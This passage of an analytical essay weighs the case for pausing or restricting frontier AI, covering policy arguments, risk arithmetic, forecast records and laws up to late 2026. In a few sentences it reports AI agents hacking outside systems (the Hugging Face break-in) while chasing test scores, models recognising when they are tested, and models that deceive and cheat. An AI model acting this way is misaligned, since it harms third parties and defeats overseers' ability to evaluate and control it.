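Governments need time to pass a law, hire people to enforce it and defend it in court. Bengio feared that human-level AI could arrive before they had finished. A late law can still work if people can repair the damage, for example by compensating someone whom a chatbot defamed, but it is much less useful otherwise. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), a mathematical model of this problem, treats research as irreversible because people who have learned to build bombs "will always know how to".

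Waiting also makes sense only if useful evidence will arrive in the meantime. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell doubted that it would, because AI companies control much of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private. Microsoft never published an account of the decisions behind its Bing chatbot's strange behaviour. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to let engineers put dangers in writing, since opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. Some dangers also leave no trace until the first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

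Casper and colleagues compared calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. In 1965, for example, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more proof. But by 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, and nobody in 2023 had comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe.

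Their proposal depends less on that comparison. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States one.

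### The case for waiting

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody could foresee what AI would do. He pointed out that people who saw the first printing presses had no idea the presses would contribute to both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion. He considered extinction one of many distant possibilities and recommended that Americans "take the plunge", because he expected large benefits and did not want to give up the American lead. He also argued that the stable world people hoped to preserve by waiting was about to end anyway.

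Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect safety. He argued that past cases don't help much, because the estimated risk depends on which ones you count. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out, which suggests a risk near 100%.

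Alexander was less convincing when he added that complete uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. Someone who has no idea whether AI will kill everyone, make everyone rich or change very little can't give each outcome 50%. Cowen's best argument still holds after Alexander's reply, because a pause would not stop wars, diseases or foreign rivals while researchers studied AI.

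Caution can also cause harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. The campaigners were sure they were saving the world from meltdowns and nuclear weapons, but when utilities burned coal instead, people breathed dirtier air and the climate warmed faster.

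A rule can also fail to address the risk it was written for. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on the largest models in 2024 and called for rules based on evidence and science. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz argued that lawmakers should first establish AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

Rules based on training compute can become outdated quickly. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer can match a model at the legal threshold with one thirty-sixth of the compute two years later. A threshold that covered every dangerous model when lawmakers wrote it would then miss some equally dangerous ones. Casper and colleagues accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but would still use it to decide who must register, since the worst result would be some unnecessary paperwork.

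Neither restricting AI nor waiting is fully reversible. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) describes a similar problem with pollution. People cannot recover the money they spend complying with regulation, which favours waiting, but they also cannot undo the environmental damage that occurs while the government waits, which favours acting.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a possible compromise. In its model, people learn about a technology both by expanding its use and by letting time pass. Expanding its use may make a danger permanent, while waiting delays the benefits. An adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the technology may grow, does best in the worst case. It is also the only policy that a regulator would not later want to abandon. To apply it to AI, however, a regulator would need a good measure of growth, and compute alone would miss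 improvements in algorithms.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing either. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, a position close to that of Casper and colleagues. A year later, in their second paper for the institute, they warned that governments that neglect society's defences may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. A reviewer for Jotwell pointed out that their case against drastic rules also allows for laws on harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

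### An illustrative calculation

A simple rule shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance of some harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the share of the risk that a restriction removes and *C* the restriction's cost. Without the restriction, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L* on average and also pay *C*. The restriction is therefore worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

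As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a restriction costs $0.55 trillion, about half a percent of the world's yearly output, and removes 20% of the risk. The threshold is then 0.55 / (0.2 × 10), or 27.5%, for a loss of $10 trillion, and 2.75% for a loss of $100 trillion.

Suppose that half the time, a clear warning would come early enough for governments to impose the same restriction later with the same effect. Acting now would then help only in the other half of cases, so the thresholds would double.

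| | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| No usable warning | 27.5% | 2.75% |
| Usable warning half the time | 55% | 5.5% |

The second row leaves out the cost of acting later. If governments pay the same $0.55 trillion when they act later, and never act on a false alarm, the 55% falls to about 43% and the 5.5% hardly changes.

Under this rule, cheap measures are easier to justify. A reporting law that costs $1 billion and removes only 1% of the risk of a $10 trillion loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is above 1%.

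Each of the four positions from 2023 disputes different numbers.

| Position | Numbers in dispute | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | The loss and the chance of a warning | Humanity could lose everything without a usable warning |
| Fear of misuse | The share of risk removed and the cost | Testing models and securing chips would prevent a lot of harm at a bearable cost |
| Concern about present harms | The chance of harm | It is 100%, because people are already suffering |
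| Scepticism | The chance of harm and the cost | A pause would sacrifice large benefits to prevent something very unlikely |

Yudkowsky and Strain were on opposing sides, but both thought that a six-month pause would do little good if the worst fears were justified. If a pause removes only 0.1% of the risk, the probability of a $100 trillion loss would have to be 550% to justify the pause's cost, which is impossible. Yudkowsky concluded that the restriction should be much stronger, and Strain concluded that governments should not impose a pause.

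Gebru and colleagues could object to the rule itself, because it adds up money regardless of who loses it. A law that cost a rich company $2 million and saved its data workers $1 million would fail the test.

The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 is some evidence that alarming events can come before any catastrophe and serve as warnings. But a warning is useful only if someone understands it, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing.

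### When the loss is everyone

The rule works badly for extinction. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that value, 8 billion deaths are a loss of $80,000 trillion, and the threshold falls to about 1 in 29,000. Even if the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 were 100 times too high, the corrected figure would still just exceed the threshold. Anyone who also counts future generations can push the threshold as close to zero as they like.

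The same arithmetic can also rule out the restriction. Cowen thought AI might help people deal with other existential threats. If delaying AI made one of those threats even slightly more likely to kill everyone, that enormous loss would count against the delay too. The answer would then depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

Averages are also a poor guide when losing a bet means never being able to bet again. The title of Alexander's essay refers to the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much of their money gamblers should stake. Suppose a gambler bets everything ten times in a row, each time with a 75% chance of doubling the money and a 25% chance of losing it all. The average result is about 58 times the starting money, but the gambler has a 94% chance of ending with nothing. A society can take risks on many inventions if it survives the failures,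 as it did with nuclear power, but the same attitude would be reckless towards an invention that could end everything.

### Who judged the pace better

Forecasts of AI progress are much easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In October 2026 Todd scored predictions covering the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Advances the leaders expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

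| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
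| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were too low, even though he had expected more than most people. The largest miss was in mathematics, where the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. The question's example was the Millennium Prize problems, which carry $1 million each. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before the survey's median date, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result.

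Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A score that doubles at a steady rate takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but the first rise looks trivial.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, overestimated the speed of AI progress. It describes AI taking over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they predicted, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a step they expected to take 12 months takes 16. But they underestimated revenue, expecting the largest AI company to be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year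 in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

These results count against sceptics who dismissed talk of rapid progress as hype. The forecasts were made after the 2023 debate, so the results don't directly test what people argued then. The results also come largely from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, so progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

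### Why faster progress does not settle the argument about harm

Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake about harm and overestimated it. AI helped novices less in the 2025 laboratory trial than experts had predicted, and nobody found the damage to the 2024 election that Marcus had feared. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

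Bengio and colleagues describe an *evaluation gap*, in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be. Tests often overstate a model's usefulness because real work is messier, and they can overstate its safety because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A jump in FrontierMath scores may therefore mean a higher chance of serious harm, but nobody can tell from the scores how much higher.

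In the illustrative rule, rapid progress affects the chance of harm and also leaves less time to respond to a warning, which favours early action. But AI that solves famous problems is also more valuable, so delaying it means giving up more benefits.

Two explanations for the missing economic effects lead to different forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will always need years to put a new ability to use. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a profound jump in its capabilities in two to ten years. If that is right, the lack of economic effects in 2026 is weak evidence about what will happen after the jump.

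In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander illustrates how such a quiet period can mislead people. He imagines someone who takes larger and larger doses of an untested drug. A friend warns against 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time nothing happens. The user decides the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The friend had said only that each dose might be dangerous, so the safe doses did not prove the warnings wrong.

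Each new model released without disaster is still some evidence that AI is less dangerous than people feared, but how much depends on what they predicted. Bengio's earliest date for superhuman AI was 2028, so an uneventful 2026 hardly counts against him, but it counts heavily against anyone who was sure in 2023 that the next model after GPT-4 would bring disaster.

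## Whether restrictions would work and what they would cost

Even a serious danger does not justify a restriction that fails to reduce it. In 2023, opponents of a pause gave four practical reasons to doubt that it would work: people could cheaply copy and run AI models, rivals would catch up with anyone who stopped, the delayed progress could arrive all at once afterwards, and the largest companies would write the rules. Governments and companies have since tried milder measures, which test some of these objections, but nobody has tried a binding pause on training.

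### Cheap copies and scarce chips

Narayanan and Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil that the pause letter treated AI like nuclear weapons or human cloning, which are expensive and therefore easier to contain. Language models cost far less to build, they wrote, and the know-how was already widespread. A 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA could run on a 2020 MacBook Air, and they put its abilities in the same class as GPT-3's.

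GPT-3 was almost three years old by then. The letter concerned models more powerful than GPT-4, which nobody could train on a laptop. The example is good evidence that governments can't take back a model once its weights are public, but weak evidence that they couldn't stop a company from training the next one. Inspectors would have few places to watch, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips and the supply depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the most advanced machines for printing them.

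Supporters of a pause wanted to use that bottleneck. In a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, backed a halt to large training runs under an agreement between countries and international corporations. The letter cited the halt to recombinant DNA experiments as a precedent, and there were others. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. But none of these halts required countries to give up a large military advantage or a technology worth trillions of dollars.

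The bottleneck also protects less over time. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and less than 50 cents in three. The estimate covers the cost of using models, not of training the first one to reach that score. A limit on training could therefore delay a dangerous ability, but once a capable open-weight model existed, the price of using one would soon deter nobody.

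American companies are already adopting Chinese open-weight models. In a report of 20 November 2026, covered by The Record, the Republican chairs of two House committees gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They wrote that the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years. If Washington restricted only American developers, their customers could switch to Chinese models. Nobody knows how many would, because these companies chose Chinese models while American ones were still available.

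### How a pause might backfire

In the forum debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote the most detailed case against a pause, *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argued that engineers make complicated systems safe by building them, watching what goes wrong and correcting it. During a pause, safety researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought already behaved well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3, when researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on and, in her view, produced theories that were mostly irrelevant to later AI.

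Amodei now agrees with her about 2023 but draws the opposite conclusion about 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an early pause "made little sense", because studying the models of that time to prevent later dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks researchers could learn a great deal from them in an extra year or two. Anthropic grew enormously in the years he says were the wrong time to stop, so he is not a neutral judge. He also doesn't address the letter's other purpose, to give governments time to write rules. Three and a half years later, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI, so a six-month pause would probably not have been long enough.

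Belrose's second worry was a *hardware overhang*. If developers stop training larger models while chips keep improving, they can make a sudden leap when the pause ends. She assumed the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/2.5) over *t* years.

| Length of pause | Improvement in hardware |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 times |
| Ten years | 16 times |
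| Twenty years | 256 times |

The first row applies her formula to the letter's six-month pause, and the result is too small to cause much of a leap. Better algorithms and stockpiled chips would add to it, but developers would have made those gains without a pause too. With a pause, they would lose the chance to learn from the models in between. Her objection is much stronger against a long ban that leaves chip research alone and ends abruptly. Governments could lift such a ban gradually, but she doubted they would do it well.

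She also assumed that progress would be gradual if nobody interfered. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If he is right, leaving developers alone did not prevent an acceleration, but this does not show that a pause would have made it milder.

Belrose was also optimistic about the underlying problem. Engineers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. The standard training method, *gradient descent*, adjusts those numbers to improve whatever score the developers choose. She argued that this training would almost surely weaken a secret plan to kill people, because such a plan does nothing to raise the score. Her argument doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents were trying to score well on a test, an aim that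 training on scores could easily strengthen.

She also expected illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad, the least cautious researchers to move to countries without a pause, and companies to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. She opposed even an effective worldwide pause, because the authority needed to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. No government has imposed a pause that would test these predictions.

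### Laws since 2023

Governments mostly chose disclosure and risk management over limits on training. Several of their rules apply to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

| Measure | Main duties for developers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
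| EU AI Act, 2024 | Document general-purpose models, respect copyright and summarise the training data; above 10^25 operations, also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and not release it if it poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
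| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes; it takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these measures stops a company from training a more capable model. SB 1047 came closest, but Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This argument resembles the containment objection.

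The EU's law goes further than the American ones that survived. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market, much as Russell proposed in 2023. The law also requires companies to summarize their training data, which meets part of what Gebru and colleagues demanded.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* investigation found OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A law that requires a company to publish a safety plan lets outsiders hold the company to that plan, but it cannot make managers act on internal warnings.

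### Three weeks without two models

The US government imposed a much blunter restriction on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

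The letter did not explain the security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic added a filter to block attempts to write exploits. The government then lifted the controls, and customers began to regain access on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

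The episode is clear evidence that a frontier model can be contained. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, one letter can take it off the market within hours. But if Anthropic was right that rival products could find the same flaws, customers lost two leading models for almost three weeks with very little gain in safety. Anthropic had an interest in making that claim, and the government never published its side. The order also limited only who could use the models, so Anthropic could still train better ones.

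### Delays that companies chose

No laboratory announced a pause in 2023, though OpenAI's plans happened to come close to one. Altman told the Senate in May that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. This delay did little to advance the letter's aims, because nobody outside OpenAI could verify it and the company's competitors kept training. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

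*Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement signed by 1,386 people at frontier AI companies, describes the same intense competitive pressure on every company and country "not to unilaterally slow" down. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, but it does not ask for a pause.

In September Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators and that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of AI, then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him within a day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already publicly opposed slowing down.

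In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wanted the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Two other researchers ran the project's model for *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The table shows how much each measure would delay various milestones.

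| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all office work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

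A delay of two or three days is only about 6% of the six weeks Anthropic gave up. The rest of that time adds no delay because the company's research continues. A wait has more effect because it applies to each new model, but in the meantime researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates come from the same project's modelling, so their rough agreement does not confirm either, and progress was slower than the project predicted in its 2025 scenario. The reason for the small effect is still convincing, because a delay to one stage of one company's work leaves everyone else, and most of that company, free to carry on.

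Even the longer wait is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he thinks the driver should stop. He first likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

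### The price of a longer delay

Small delays seem to cost little. Reuters reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to severely damage the company.

A pause long enough to matter would do much more harm, and not only to shareholders. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so a one-year delay to a treatment that would save one in ten of them would mean about a million more deaths. That calculation assumes that a year's pause in training would delay the treatment by a year. If clinical trials take most of the time, the delay would be much shorter.

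If governments paused development of only the largest general-purpose models, researchers would still have the systems they already use, so medical work would slow but not stop. Nobody has measured how much of AI's medical value depends on the next model, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

### Who writes the rules

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2023 that the pause letter helped the companies it was meant to regulate, because fear of misuse gave them an excuse to keep their models secret. Rules with fixed costs can also protect large companies. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $5 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 10%.

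Lawmakers have mostly avoided that problem. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, also varies its requirements by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Some large companies have also opposed regulation, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did with SB 1047.

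Companies can also influence a law by weakening it. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were. The circulated draft is better evidence of an attempt to shape the rules than general suspicion about motives.

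David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge has some basis. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and a rule that slows everyone equally can preserve the leader's advantage. But the plan would also give outsiders access to Anthropic and let the government block its models. Amodei also made two requests that would be odd from a company seeking only protection. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

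The alternative Sacks praised gave companies even more control. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", Basu reported, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Voluntary self-regulation does not answer the objection that regulation will let companies write the rules.

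Congress has moved away from one thing that AI companies might have wanted, a federal law that overrides the states. A bipartisan draft in June would have blocked state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December there were three main proposals, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, but they differ in other ways:

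- The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model, as Altman suggested in 2023. In effect it would put the Trump administration's existing practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a draft for discussion, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

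None of the three is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but the full House had not taken up any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Events so far support the fear that companies will try to shape regulation, but they cannot show whether companies would succeed in controlling a regulator that does not yet exist.

### A pause that includes China

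Strain dismissed the letter's call for a government moratorium with "Good luck getting China to comply". Rivalry has since proved an obstacle to a slowdown among companies, which supported one in public but delayed very little on their own. It is still unknown whether rivalry would defeat an agreement between governments, because the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents but has not offered it a binding pause.

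Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. As in 2023, he would rely on chip controls and the American lead to gain time. Lifland thinks that lead is far too short, because making superintelligence safe would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. His organisation's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

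Both plans depend on whether inspectors could detect a large secret training run. The small number of chip makers would help them, but improving algorithms would make their job harder every year. Before committing to a pause, governments could test the inspections by tracking chips and checking reported training runs at a few data centres in each country. A treaty would be easy to cheat on if the inspectors missed runs that the hosts had deliberately hidden, but if they found nearly all of them, the objection that rivals would secretly carry on would be much weaker.
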